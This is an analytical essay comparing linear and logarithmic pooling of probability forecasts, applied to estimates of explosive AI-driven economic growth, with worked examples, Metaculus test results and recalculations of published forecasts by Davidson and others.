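Tammet and colleagues prove that the linear and logarithmic pools of two forecasts always lead to the same action at a threshold of one half. In their simulations, using the wrong rule can also make little difference. When one of two readings of a question applies and the average is exactly right, the logarithmic pool loses only 0.002 bits per question, where losing one bit means ending up with half as much money in a series of even-odds bets. But the simulations don't include the pair of reports 30% and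 one in a million. If each model is equally likely to be right, the logarithmic pool of that pair loses 0.98 bits, which nearly halves a bettor's money each time. The choice of rule therefore matters far more in the growth problem than in the simulated case.

### A prize worth 500 against a sure 10

Preparing for explosive growth is one decision with one threshold, so it is better to examine that threshold directly. Toby Ord argued for this in the discussion of Sevilla's recommendation to average log odds. He worried that optimising a forecast for the quadratic or log score is the wrong aim when the forecast will be used to calculate an expected value.

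In Ord's example, one option is worth a sure 10, and the other is a gamble worth 500 with some probability and nothing otherwise. The gamble is better if that probability is above 2%. Two experts put it at 10% and 0.1%. Linear pooling gives 5.05%, for an expected value of 25.25, while logarithmic pooling gives about 1%, for an expected value of about 5. Ord thinks taking the gamble is right.

He then changes the second expert's probability to one in a billion. The gamble is still worth 25 under the linear pool. Under the logarithmic pool it is worth about 0.005, and it would still be worth less than the sure 10 if the prize were 1,000 times larger. If the second expert's probability is exactly zero, no prize is large enough to make the gamble beat the sure 10 under the logarithmic pool. Ord called this result "crazy", since one of the two experts still thinks there is a 10% chance of winning.

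The linear pool works well here because the value of a gamble is proportional to its probability, so averaging the experts' probabilities and then calculating the value gives the same answer as calculating the value under each expert and averaging those. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggested, as a rule of thumb, averaging on the scale where the quantity that matters is linear, which for a bet is the probability. The reader thought log odds were the natural scale for forecasting, but AlexMennen saw no such difference between forecasting and betting, since a proper score encourages the same reports as choosing the odds at which one would be indifferent between the two sides of a bet.

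Preparation for explosive growth has the same structure as Ord's gamble. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on plans that would save $20 billion, but only if explosive growth came. In the opening case the expected saving is $3.0 billion under the linear pool and $0.4 billion under the logarithmic pool, so preparing is worth the cost only under the linear pool. The two pools lead to different decisions whenever the saving is between about 7 and 49 times the cost. If the saturating model's probability of explosive growth drops from 0.1% to one in a million, the upper end of that range rises from 49 to about 1,500.

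Preparation is rarely all or nothing. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the eventual saving, the best budget is proportional to the probability of explosive growth. Linear pooling then gives a budget 7.4 times as large as logarithmic pooling does in the opening case, and 229 times as large if the saturating model puts the probability of explosive growth at one in a million.

Sevilla was not fully persuaded, because he thought the example worked only by implicitly supposing that one expert has the right assumptions and nobody knows which. Another participant objected to the extreme figures, since a good forecaster who says one in a billion must have very strong evidence, which a pool should take seriously. Ord replied that scientific experts often build a model, calculate a probability of 10^−12 and then report it as their own. The figure of one in 10^141, from fitting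 a normal curve to a growth survey, is this sort of number.

### How long until it happens

Ord's second example goes against the linear pool. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, and the value of some decision is proportional to how long the institution lasts. The linear pool, 5.05%, implies a lifespan of 19.8 years. The logarithmic pool, about 1%, implies about 100 years, which Ord thinks is better. He argues that it is better still to calculate the expected lifespan under each expert, 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those to get 505 years.

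An expected lifespan of 505 years corresponds to a yearly chance of 0.198%, which is the harmonic mean of the two estimates and far below either pool. It is this low because lifespan is inversely proportional to the yearly chance, so a long lifespan under one expert dominates the average.

The example counts against pooling a yearly rate and then holding it fixed. It doesn't count against assuming that one expert is right, because the figure of 505 comes from that assumption. If each expert has an even chance of being right, the chance of failure in the first year really is 5.05%. Each year of survival then shifts weight to the optimist, so the chance of failure in the next year falls to 2.7% after ten years and 0.15% after fifty.

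The growth models behave in the same way. With constant yearly chances that add up to 30% and 0.1% by 2100, the explosive model implies an average wait of about 211 years and the saturating model one of about 75,000 years. The expected wait is therefore:

| Method | Expected wait for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Linear pool of the yearly chances | about 420 years |
| Logarithmic pool of the yearly chances | about 4,000 years |
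| Average of the two models' waits | about 37,600 years |

The last figure is correct if one of the models is right and their yearly chances stay constant forever, but it is consistent with a 15.05% chance of explosive growth by 2100. Ord gives a similar example in which one surveyor puts the chance that a rented flat collapses tonight at 50% and another puts it at one in ten trillion. It would be unwise to sleep there, even though the expected number of nights before it collapses is enormous.

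The expected saving from preparing for explosive growth depends on the chance that growth explodes before some date. The cost might depend on the wait, if the plan needs a yearly payment until explosive growth arrives. If payments stop in 2100 at the latest, the expected number of payments is about 69 when one averages the models' answers and about 74 under the logarithmic pool of the yearly chances. The choice of pooling rule therefore hardly affects the cost of such a plan, but it changes the expected saving by a factor of seven.

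### When both experts are missing half the answer

In Ord's third example, a three-card game, two players each estimate a 50% chance that the third player wins. Together, their estimates imply a 100% chance, which no average of the two can reach.

A condition in Neyman's thesis helps to identify such cases. Signals are "substitutes" if each new one reduces the expected error less when the forecaster already knows others. In the card game, before anyone looks, the expected squared error of a forecast that the third player wins is 0.222. Learning the first player's card reduces it by 0.056, and learning the second player's card then removes the remaining 0.167. The second card reduces the error three times as much as the first, so the cards are not substitutes.

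Growth forecasts could fail it too. Suppose that explosive growth happens if, and only if, AI can replace workers and electricity supply can keep up. A computer scientist has established the first condition, an energy economist has established the second, and each gives the other's condition a 50% chance. Both therefore report a 50% chance of explosive growth, although their combined knowledge implies that it is certain. Forecasters who mostly read the same papers and use the same statistics probably have information that is closer to substitutes, so some kind of average is reasonable for them. The example is a good reason to ask each modeller which condition their probability depends on.

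### The lottery objection

The main objection to linear pooling is that a single exotic model can determine how resources are spent. However low the other models' probabilities are, the pooled probability can't fall below that model's weight times its probability, so a large enough claimed benefit always justifies the spending. The clearest example is a lottery ticket that nine people give a one-in-100-million chance of winning and a tenth person gives one in ten, which makes the linear pool about 1%.

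Suppose the ticket costs $2, the jackpot is $100 million, and the nine are right, so the ticket is worth $1. The linear pool values it at about $1 million, which is absurd. The logarithmic pool values it at about $5, which is much closer but still above the price. A forecaster who gives the tenth person the same weight as everyone else would therefore wrongly buy the ticket under either formula.

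The linear pool gives the right answer, not to buy the ticket, if the tenth person's weight is below about one in ten million. Lotteries quickly provide enough evidence to justify a weight that low. Each losing ticket bought by someone who claims a one-in-ten chance of winning multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9. Starting from a weight of one tenth, about 130 losing tickets bring it below that threshold.

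Ten years without explosive growth would barely change the explosive model's weight. Learning weights from past scores wouldn't help much either, because a question about growth by 2100 resolves only once. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, for scores with a limited range, a forecaster who adjusts the weights after each resolved question does nearly as well over many questions as with the best fixed weights. The total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of questions.

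The weight on the explosive model therefore has to come from judging its assumptions, and the planning example shows how precise that judgement must be. When the saving is 20 times the cost, preparation is worthwhile if the explosive model has at least a 16% chance of being right. When the saving is 100 times the cost, 3% is enough. A sceptic who thinks the explosive model is as bad as the tenth person's lottery estimate can give it a weight below those figures, but would then have to defend that weight. Under the logarithmic pool, the same sceptic could keep equal weights and reach the same decision by quoting a smaller probability of explosive growth.

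Exotic models can also distort the logarithmic pool in either direction, even with little weight. Suppose an exotic model with 1% of the weight puts the odds of explosive growth at 10^300 to 1 in favor, and a conventional model with the other 99% puts the probability at 0.1%. The linear pool gives 1.1%, and the logarithmic pool gives 52%. If the exotic model instead puts the odds at 10^300 to 1 against, and the conventional model puts the probability at 30%, the linear pool gives 29.7% and the logarithmic pool gives 0.04%.

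Part of the objection holds whatever weights are chosen. If somebody claims that preparation would save a million times its cost, a weight of one in 300,000 on the explosive model is enough to justify the spending, and few people can honestly claim to be certain enough about a theory of growth to set the weight lower. The logarithmic pool would also approve the spending, since it gives explosive growth a probability of 0.065%. In that case the claimed saving needs checking, which no pooling rule can do.

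## What tests on resolved forecasts show

Nobody can yet score a forecast about growth by 2100, but forecasting tournaments and websites have hundreds of questions that resolved within months or a few years. Anyone with the data can calculate the forecast each pooling rule would have produced and compare it with what happened. In the best-known comparisons, the logarithmic pool scored better than the linear pool. Whether it would also be better for combining two growth models depends on why it did better on those questions.

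### A tournament with 69 questions

When Sevilla first recommended the logarithmic pool as a default, he cited one study of real forecasts that directly supported it. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, took the predictions of more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events and compared several ways of pooling them. Under the Brier score, averaging log odds beat both averaging probabilities and taking the median. Some more elaborate methods did better than all three, and the best was the one the study proposed, which averages the log odds and then multiplies the result by a factor d:

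```
extremized log odds = d × pooled log odds
```

When d is above 1, this pushes the forecast away from 50%, so forecasters call it extremizing. If d is 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84.5%, one of 30% becomes 15.5%, and one of 50% doesn't change.

The best value of d for the tournament data was between about 1.2 and 3.9, which would turn 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. According to the online summary *Aggregating forecasts*, the study chose d to fit the data at hand, and its assumptions about how forecasts are distributed did not match the real ones. The method still beat the mean, the median and a linear pool reshaped with a beta curve. Choosing d in hindsight probably explains some of its lead, but it can't explain why plain averaging of log odds also beat plain averaging of probabilities.

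An earlier report from the same research programme, *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012), shows that a linear pool can benefit from extremizing too. More than 2,000 people answered dozens of questions about international politics over a year. Averaging their probabilities and then extremizing the average gave the lowest errors, with the median a close second. Extremizing each person's forecast before averaging worked poorly, partly because some people answered 0 or 1, which have infinite log odds, so the veto is a practical problem even with human forecasters.

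### Why extremizing helped

Ungar and colleagues explain the benefit by noting that uninformed people pull an average towards 50%. If half of a group knows that an event is 90% likely and the other half knows nothing and says 50%, the average is 70%, even though the group has enough information to say 90%. Errors are also uneven, because someone whose best estimate should be 90% can err by at most 10 points upwards but by up to 90 points downwards.

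Jonathan Baron and colleagues also argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that random errors pull the average forecast towards 50%, because the probability scale is compressed at both ends. This doesn't happen to the median, or arguably to the average of the log odds. A logarithmic pool may therefore need less extremizing than a linear pool.

Another explanation is that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar imagine a coin drawn at random from a basket that contains one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at two thirds. The right pooled forecast is two thirds if they saw the same flip and four fifths if they saw different flips. Their reports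 are identical in both cases, so the right amount of extremizing depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

None of these explanations fits the growth models well. A saturating model gives a probability near zero rather than near 50%, and any correction for its assumptions should raise that probability. The modellers also share most of their data, which makes them more like the forecasters who saw the same coin flip.

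Extremizing also requires a decision about which probability to push away from. Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor that does best in the worst case when the sources' information consists of substitutes. It is 1.29 for two sources and approaches 1.73 for large groups. They apply it to the distance from a baseline, which need not be 50%:

```
extremized log odds = baseline + d × (average log odds − baseline)
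```

Sevilla adapted this formula to averages of log odds. With d at 1.29, it gives these results for the 30% and the 0.1% of the opening case:

| Baseline for explosive growth | Extremized logarithmic pool |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 8.9% |

For an election or a ceasefire, the baseline can be the share of similar questions that resolved "yes". Forecasters have no such share for explosive growth, and using the usual 50% would mean assuming, before looking at the evidence, that it is as likely as not.

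### Metaculus questions

The largest direct comparison uses Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events and updates those forecasts over time. A participant in the discussion of Sevilla's recommendation wrote a script that pooled, under several rules, the site's forecasts for 847 resolved yes/no questions. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The script calculated each pool both with equal weights and with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

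| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Averaged log odds, extremized with d = 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

The three plain rules rank in the same order in all four columns. Averaged log odds again came first on a later set of 330 recent questions, with a log score of 0.290 against 0.310 for averaged probabilities and a Brier score of 0.090 against 0.094. Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* cited the Metaculus results as evidence against the essay's conclusion.

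The differences are consistent but small. A forecaster who always gave 69.1% to the outcome that happened would get a log score of 0.370, and one who always gave 67.6% would get 0.392. The choice of rule therefore made a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in the probability given to the actual outcome on a typical question.

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the log score by 0.039 for averaged log odds and by 0.046 for averaged probabilities, about twice the gap between the two rules. Even averaged probabilities, the worst of the unweighted rules, did better with those weights than averaged log odds did without them. The script's author thought that weighting by the forecasters' past accuracy worked better still. Neither kind of weighting is much use for growth models, because a model of growth to 2100 has no resolved forecasts of that length and an old model isn't necessarily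 out of date.

The results depend on the habits of one forecasting community. The script also tested the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without rescaling, which always gives a lower figure than the logarithmic pool. This unscaled mean scored slightly better, 0.368 against 0.370. Metaculus users tended to expect more events than happened, which slightly favoured any rule that leaned towards "no". The advantage had disappeared when Sevilla later reran the test.

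### Is the gain only extremeness?

AlexMennen suggested that the logarithmic pool did well because averaging log odds gives more extreme forecasts than averaging probabilities, and the forecasters in these tests were underconfident as a group. Any rule that made their average more extreme would therefore have looked good. He did not expect the logarithmic pool to keep its lead once each pool had been extremized by the best amount for it.

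Sevilla ran that test on 899 Metaculus questions, again giving recent forecasts more weight, and chose the factor for each rule that gave roughly the best log score:

| Rule | Log score, plain | Log score, extremized | Brier score, plain | Brier score, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged log odds | 0.370 | 0.350 (d = 1.55) | 0.116 | 0.111 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.392 | 0.355 (d = 1.60) | 0.122 | 0.112 |

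Extremizing both pools shrinks the gap in log score from 0.022 to 0.005, so AlexMennen was right about roughly three quarters of the difference. The remaining 0.005 favours averaged log odds, but it is weak evidence because it is small and the extremizing factors were fitted to the same questions.

His premise doesn't always hold, because a logarithmic pool can be less extreme than a linear one. If four forecasters say 90% and a fifth says one in 10,000, the average probability is 72% and the logarithmic pool is 48%. The single very low forecast pulls the logarithmic pool close to 50%, despite the four confident ones.

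The Metaculus script's author doubted that extremizing would keep helping. Some factor will always improve past scores unless the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and by Metaculus's own measure its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards. In the earlier table, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 improved the Brier score by 0.001 but worsened the log score by 0.016. When the author set the factor each time from the previous 100 questions, the extremized forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the plain logarithmic pool over the next 200 or so questions.

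The right factor can also be below 1. Suppose that two sources have independent evidence, start from a prior of 50% and both overstate their log odds by a factor k. A result of Tammet and colleagues implies that the correct pool multiplies their average log odds by 2/k. The average should be doubled if the sources are calibrated (k = 1) and left unchanged, as in the plain logarithmic pool, if k = 2. If k is above 2, the correct pool is closer to 50% than the plain logarithmic pool. A normal curve that gives explosive growth one chance in 10^141 implies log odds of about −325. If the experts behind the curve would have said 1%, whose log odds are −4.6, the curve overstates their log odds by a factor of about 70.

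Linear pooling wins on some forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combining forecasts from weaker language models, had one group of nine models answer the same 1,557 sub-questions. It formed 28 pairs from eight of the models and pooled each pair with weights learned from data. Linear pooling matched or beat the group's benchmark in 27 pairs, and log-odds pooling did so in 2. Linear pooling had the better Brier score in every pair, by 0.018 to 0.038. This gap is larger than the one on Metaculus and in the opposite direction.

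This group is a case study from an appendix about when linear pooling succeeds, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens. It does show that the ranking on Metaculus doesn't always hold. Overconfident models may be one reason for the reversal, since averaging probabilities limits the damage that a confident wrong answer can do.

### No near-zero forecasts

The Metaculus script calculated every pool on a grid from 1% to 99% in one-point steps, so it never applied a pooling rule to a forecast below 1%. A saturating model that gives explosive growth a probability of 0.1% or one in a million is outside that range.

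The rule that did well on Metaculus averaged log odds with a limit on how extreme each source could be. Anyone who uses that result to justify logarithmic pooling of growth models should arguably adopt the limit too. Raising the saturating model's 0.1% to a floor of 1% increases the logarithmic pool from 2.0% to 6.2%, compared with 15.5% for the linear pool.

Older evidence has the same gap. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, had ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, assess probabilities for 100 two-alternative questions, with several forms of discussion. He compared the linear pool, a weighted geometric mean and a third method modelled on racetrack betting. Simple mathematical pooling without discussion generally scored about as well as the probabilities people gave after interacting, while discussion made the forecasts more extreme and less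 well calibrated. The linear and geometric rules performed similarly. Sevilla pointed out that the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules rarely differ by much. In his simulations, when the forecasts range from about 10% to 90%, the pools usually differ by at most 3 percentage points.

Large groups also hide the effect of an extreme forecast. Suppose 77 Metaculus users say 30% and one says one in a million. The logarithmic pool is 26.6% and the linear pool is 29.6%, so the choice of rule makes little difference. If only one source gives each forecast, the logarithmic pool is 0.065% and the linear pool is 15%. Tests on crowds are therefore a poor guide to cases where the extreme source has half the weight.

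By a rough calculation, four misses on events like explosive growth would erase the logarithmic pool's entire lead on Metaculus. That lead is 0.022 points of log score per question, or about 18.6 points over 847 questions. If explosive growth happens, the logarithmic pool's forecast of 0.065% scores 5.4 points worse than the linear pool's 15%. The Metaculus data contain no evidence on whether such events happen more or less often than the 2.9% at which the two pools break even.

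The sources of the forecasts also differ. Metaculus forecasters answered questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, and they could see the community's forecast and react to it. People who give 1% there have usually allowed for the chance that they are wrong. A growth model's probability often doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong, so a model's 0.1% may deserve less trust than a person's.

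### Tests on whole distributions

Economists have tested pooling on whole probability curves, mostly for inflation, output growth and financial returns, where a new outcome arrives every month or quarter. The linear pool is the standard rule in this field, and the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia both use it to combine the probability forecasts in their surveys of professional forecasters.

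The linear pool's main fault in this setting is that it is too spread out. *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2019), a Bundesbank discussion paper, gives an example, shown here with simple numbers. Let inflation be the sum of three independent parts, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the first part, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each honestly reports a normal distribution with a variance of 2. The linear pool adds their disagreement to that uncertainty, so its variance is 2.5 on average. But the average of their central forecasts is more accurate than either one alone, with an expected squared error of only 1.5.

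They prove that whenever every member's stated variance matches its average squared error, the linear pool's variance is too large on average, by at least the average disagreement. In the example, disagreement also doesn't help predict how large the error will be, so including it only adds noise. They propose a centred linear pool, which removes the disagreement by moving every curve to the common mean before averaging. In the example, this lowers the variance from 2.5 to 2. The centred pool beat the ordinary linear pool in their tests on inflation and stock returns.

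Another remedy is quantile averaging, which Karger and colleagues use in their 2026 survey. It averages two forecasters' medians, their 90th percentiles and so on, rather than the probabilities they give to growth below 3%. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compares the two methods on forecasts of output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both methods give the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance. In these data it did better than the average of probabilities, both when that average was underconfident and when it was overconfident.

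Taking the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities has a similar advantage. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually calibrated. With only two growth models, though, the median equals the mean, so this method gives the same result as the linear pool.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends the result that the linear pool is underconfident to a large family of scores that includes the Brier score, and shows that the problem depends on how much the members disagree. Quantile combinations can be better calibrated than the linear pool, but they too can lose a strict form of calibration that each member had. Disagreement also has an advantage, since under these scores the linear pool beats the average member by exactly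 the amount the members disagree.

These remedies have strange effects on rival growth models. For the two normal curves pooled earlier, centred on 2% and 35%, the four rules give these results at equal weights:

| Rule | Growth under 5% | 5% to 30% | Over 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 50.0% | 15.4% | 34.6% |
| Centred linear pool | 4.4% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Quantile average | 0.7% | 97.5% | 1.8% |
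| Logarithmic pool | 97.1% | 2.9% | Nearly 0 |

The quantile average gives a 97.5% chance of growth between 5% and 30%, while the explosive model gives 31% and the saturating model 0.1%. The quantile average also gives almost no chance of ordinary growth, which is almost certain under the saturating model. Averaging percentiles makes sense when forecasters disagree about whether inflation will be 2% or 3%, because the truth may well be in between. Growth of 18.5% is possible, but neither growth model gives a reason to expect it.

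The proof that the linear pool is too spread out doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that each member's stated variance matches its average squared error. Suppose the saturating and explosive growth models are equally likely to be right, and their stated variances are 1 and 100. Their central forecasts are about 33 points apart, so each has an average squared error of 595, far above its stated variance. The linear pool's variance is 323, which equals the average squared error around its centre, so its wide spread is correct. Most of that variance comes from the disagreement between the models, which Knüppel and Krüger want to remove.

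### Old forecasts that would be a closer test

A better test for the growth problem would use old questions on which one model nearly ruled out a large change and another gave it a substantial probability. Researchers would collect the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, fix the weights and any floor on small probabilities in advance, and score both pools. Collecting the forecasts first matters because people remember the confident denials that turned out to be wrong and rarely write about the many that turned out to be right.

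A test can distinguish the two pools without many questions. Suppose one model gives 30% and another gives 0.1% on each of 30 independent questions. If the linear pool's 15.05% is the true rate, there is about a 0.7% chance that none of the events happens. If the logarithmic pool's 2.03% is the true rate, that chance is about 54%. The two pools score equally well at a true rate of 6.6% under the log score and 8.5% under the quadratic score.

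National growth records offer more test cases than the single history of world growth, and some countries moved from slow to much faster growth. Researchers could fit a constant-trend model and a model that allows accelerating growth to each country's data up to some year, then use each model to estimate the chance that growth would triple within 20 years. Countries whose growth accelerated together, or in the same export boom, should each count as less than one question. Catch-up growth is also an imperfect stand-in for 30% growth at the technological frontier.

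A record of resolved forecasts from trend-based growth models would measure how often events happen after such models have nearly ruled them out, which forecasters now have to guess. If events that these models put at 0.1% happened 1% of the time, a forecaster could raise the saturating model's probability of explosive growth from 0.1% to 1% before pooling.

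## How published growth forecasts were combined

A few forecasters have combined conflicting views about explosive growth into one probability, and some published enough of their working for a reader to recalculate it with another pooling rule. Davidson published the most detail. In the main text of his report, he commits only to a probability above 10%, but in an appendix he builds up a figure of about 30% in stages. He calls the process a pragmatic guide that involves difficult judgement calls, and writes that on another day his answer might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

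The 30% is his probability that world output per person will grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. He gives about 8% to a weaker acceleration (growth above 5% a year for more than twenty years), about 25% to growth within its recent range, and about 40% to a slowdown. The four figures add up to 103% because he rounded them.

### Davidson's sum, step by step

Davidson first asks how likely it is that a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely, will exist by 2080. That date leaves two decades for growth to build up before 2100, which he thinks is more than enough.

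He had three sources for this probability. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated when the computing power needed for transformative AI would become affordable. Her best guess implied about 70% by 2080 and her low-end estimate about 40%. Davidson settled on 50%, mainly because he put less weight than she did on the quickest routes to such AI. The second source was a survey of AI researchers, whose average answers for 2080 were about 30% or about 60% depending on the wording of the question, and from which he took 45%. The third was his own earlier report, which used historical analogies and gave 15%. He put 70% of the weight on Cotra's framework and 15% on each of the others:

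```
0.70 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%
```

This is a linear pool, although Davidson doesn't call it one. A logarithmic pool with the same weights gives 42.8%:

```
0.70 × 0 + 0.15 × (−0.20) + 0.15 × (−1.73) = −0.29   →   42.8%
```

The two rules differ by about one percentage point, because none of the three sources is extreme.

Next he estimates the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. He puts 80% on AI having a strong tendency to do so, and 75% on no unforeseen bottleneck getting in the way, which makes 60%. He also allows 2% for explosive growth without such AI, for instance from computer emulations of human brains. The total is:

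```
0.44 × 60% + 0.56 × 2% = 27.5%
```

Davidson rounds this to 30%. Several of his other choices matter more than the pooling rule in the first step.

| Change to the calculation | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Logarithmic pool in the first step | 26.8% |
| 10% chance of explosive growth without such AI, instead of 2% | 32.0% |
| 75% chance of explosive growth given such AI, instead of 60% | 34.1% |
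| Cotra's best guess of 70% in the first step, instead of 50% | 35.6% |

He considered the second and third of these changes himself. He thought a chance of 5% to 10% without AI could be reasonable, and he would have picked about 75% for the other figure if he had chosen it directly instead of multiplying two numbers.

The last line of his calculation is a second linear pool, weighted by the chance that AI arrives in time. A logarithmic pool of the 60% and the 2% would give 11.9%. Few people would use one here, because AI either arrives in time or does not, and the law of total probability determines how to combine the two cases.

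### If one theory had nearly ruled out an explosion

Davidson's 80% depends on how he weighted different theories of growth. He gave about 80% of his weight to theories in which growth ultimately comes from research, and these predict explosive growth if AI can replace workers. He raised the figure to 90% because some rival theories predict the same, then cut it back to 80% in case none of the theories can be trusted in a world where machines replace people entirely.

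Suppose the remaining 20% had instead gone to a saturating model, and the favoured theories gave explosive growth a 95% chance if no unforeseen bottleneck appeared. The table shows the pooled probability for this step and the overall probability after the rest of Davidson's calculation.

| Saturating model (20% weight) | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Overall, linear | Overall, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
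| 0.1% | 76% | 73% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| One in a million | 76% | 40% | 26.2% | 14.3% |
| One in 10^12 | 76% | 4% | 26.2% | 2.4% |

If the saturating model gives explosive growth a probability of 0.1%, the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling still hardly matters, because that model has only a fifth of the weight. If it gives one in a million, the logarithmic pool puts the overall probability slightly below the range Davidson thought he might give on another day. If it gives one in 10^12, the logarithmic pool puts the overall probability at 2.4%, nearly half of which comes from his allowance for explosive growth without AI.

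The comparison is hypothetical because Davidson's own 20% did not represent a model of this kind. He explains that most of it represents the possibility that no existing theory describes such a world well. His sum nonetheless counts the 20% as contributing no explosive growth. This simplification matters little in a linear pool. If he had given explosive growth a 10% chance in the case where no theory fits, his total would have risen only from 27.5% to 28.4%. In a logarithmic pool with the same weights, the zero would have eliminated the whole contribution from AI and left 1.1%, even though most of the 20% reflected doubt about the theories rather than confidence that explosive growth would not happen.

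Davidson also describes a looser way to combine the two historical trends, the steady growth since 1900 and the acceleration over ten thousand years. Before considering any theory, he would put some weight on both, with more on the steady trend for the near future and more on the accelerating trend for longer horizons.

Weights that change with the forecast year are hard to interpret as the probability that a model is correct, because that probability can't depend on the year being forecast. Davidson's growth multiplier model gives explosive growth a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2093, while a steady trend gives it almost none. With half the weight on each, the linear pool is about 5% by 2036 and 25% by 2093. If the growth multiplier model gets only a fifth of the weight for 2036, the pooled chance for that year drops to about 2%. In effect, the forecaster accepts the model but thinks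 its timetable is too fast. Davidson's final calculation deals with timing more directly, by making most of the probability of explosive growth depend on when AI arrives.

### Even odds, and a warning about both extremes

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They reached this figure by considering nine objections to explosive growth and judging how likely each one is to block it, rather than by averaging sources.

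Their estimate for resource bottlenecks shows how they moved from a calculation to a conclusion. Growth has accelerated roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era and has met about one new bottleneck, the slowdown in population growth. A simple statistical rule for rare events gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They then look at particular candidates, such as land and energy, and find room for output to expand about a hundredfold. They conclude that a resource bottleneck is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, with a probability well below 40%.

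Combining nine such verdicts into one number requires a view on how the objections are related. The paper warns against multiplying the probabilities as if the objections were independent, because several depend on the same unknown, which is how easily the economy can substitute automated tasks for those that only people can do. Suppose, for illustration, that four objections each have a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth and a fifth has a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none of them blocks it is 39%. If they overlap as much as possible, so that the first four always block growth together and the fifth does so only when they do, the chance is 80%. Neither pooling rule helps with this step, because pooling combines several opinions about one event, whereas this step requires the probability that none of several obstacles blocks growth.

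Later papers have sometimes changed what these probabilities refer to. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds as conditional on AI that can broadly replace human labour, but the original estimate is the probability of both the automation and the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but his figure already accounts for the chance that no such AI arrives. Multiplying the 30% by Davidson's 44% chance of AI, as that description would suggest, gives about 13%, less than half his actual estimate.

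According to Davidson, Cotra's draft report defined transformative AI as AI that raises growth in world output to about 20% to 30% a year, and gave it a probability of about 80% by 2100. Davidson used her framework only for the arrival of AI and estimated the effect on growth separately, which explains much of the difference between her figure and his.

Potlogea and Ho give no probability of their own, though they warn against figures below 1% or above 99%. The more cautious version of their growth model, GATE, does include a small pool: investors plan for a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can automate all of them. With that uncertainty, and with AI companies capturing only part of the benefit of their research, the best level of AI investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho left such obstacles out of the default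 version partly because adding more and more of them might amount to forcing the model to produce a desired answer. The same worry applies to a forecaster who adjusts a saturating model's probability until the pool looks sensible.

### The 2026 survey

The survey by Karger and colleagues ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. It took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups.

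Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robots can work in any American home.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days.

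| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Skilled forecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These averages are linear pools of individual people's forecasts. The economists' median for the rapid scenario was lower, at 10%. The respondents' answers weren't fully independent, because the survey showed everyone the average answers from an earlier panel, which had put rapid progress at 22.3%.

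Another panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability. The growth forecasts differed much less between the two surveys. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 4.0% a year in that panel and 3.5% in the main survey. The differences may partly reflect the different people recruited for each panel.

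### Two ways to combine the same answers

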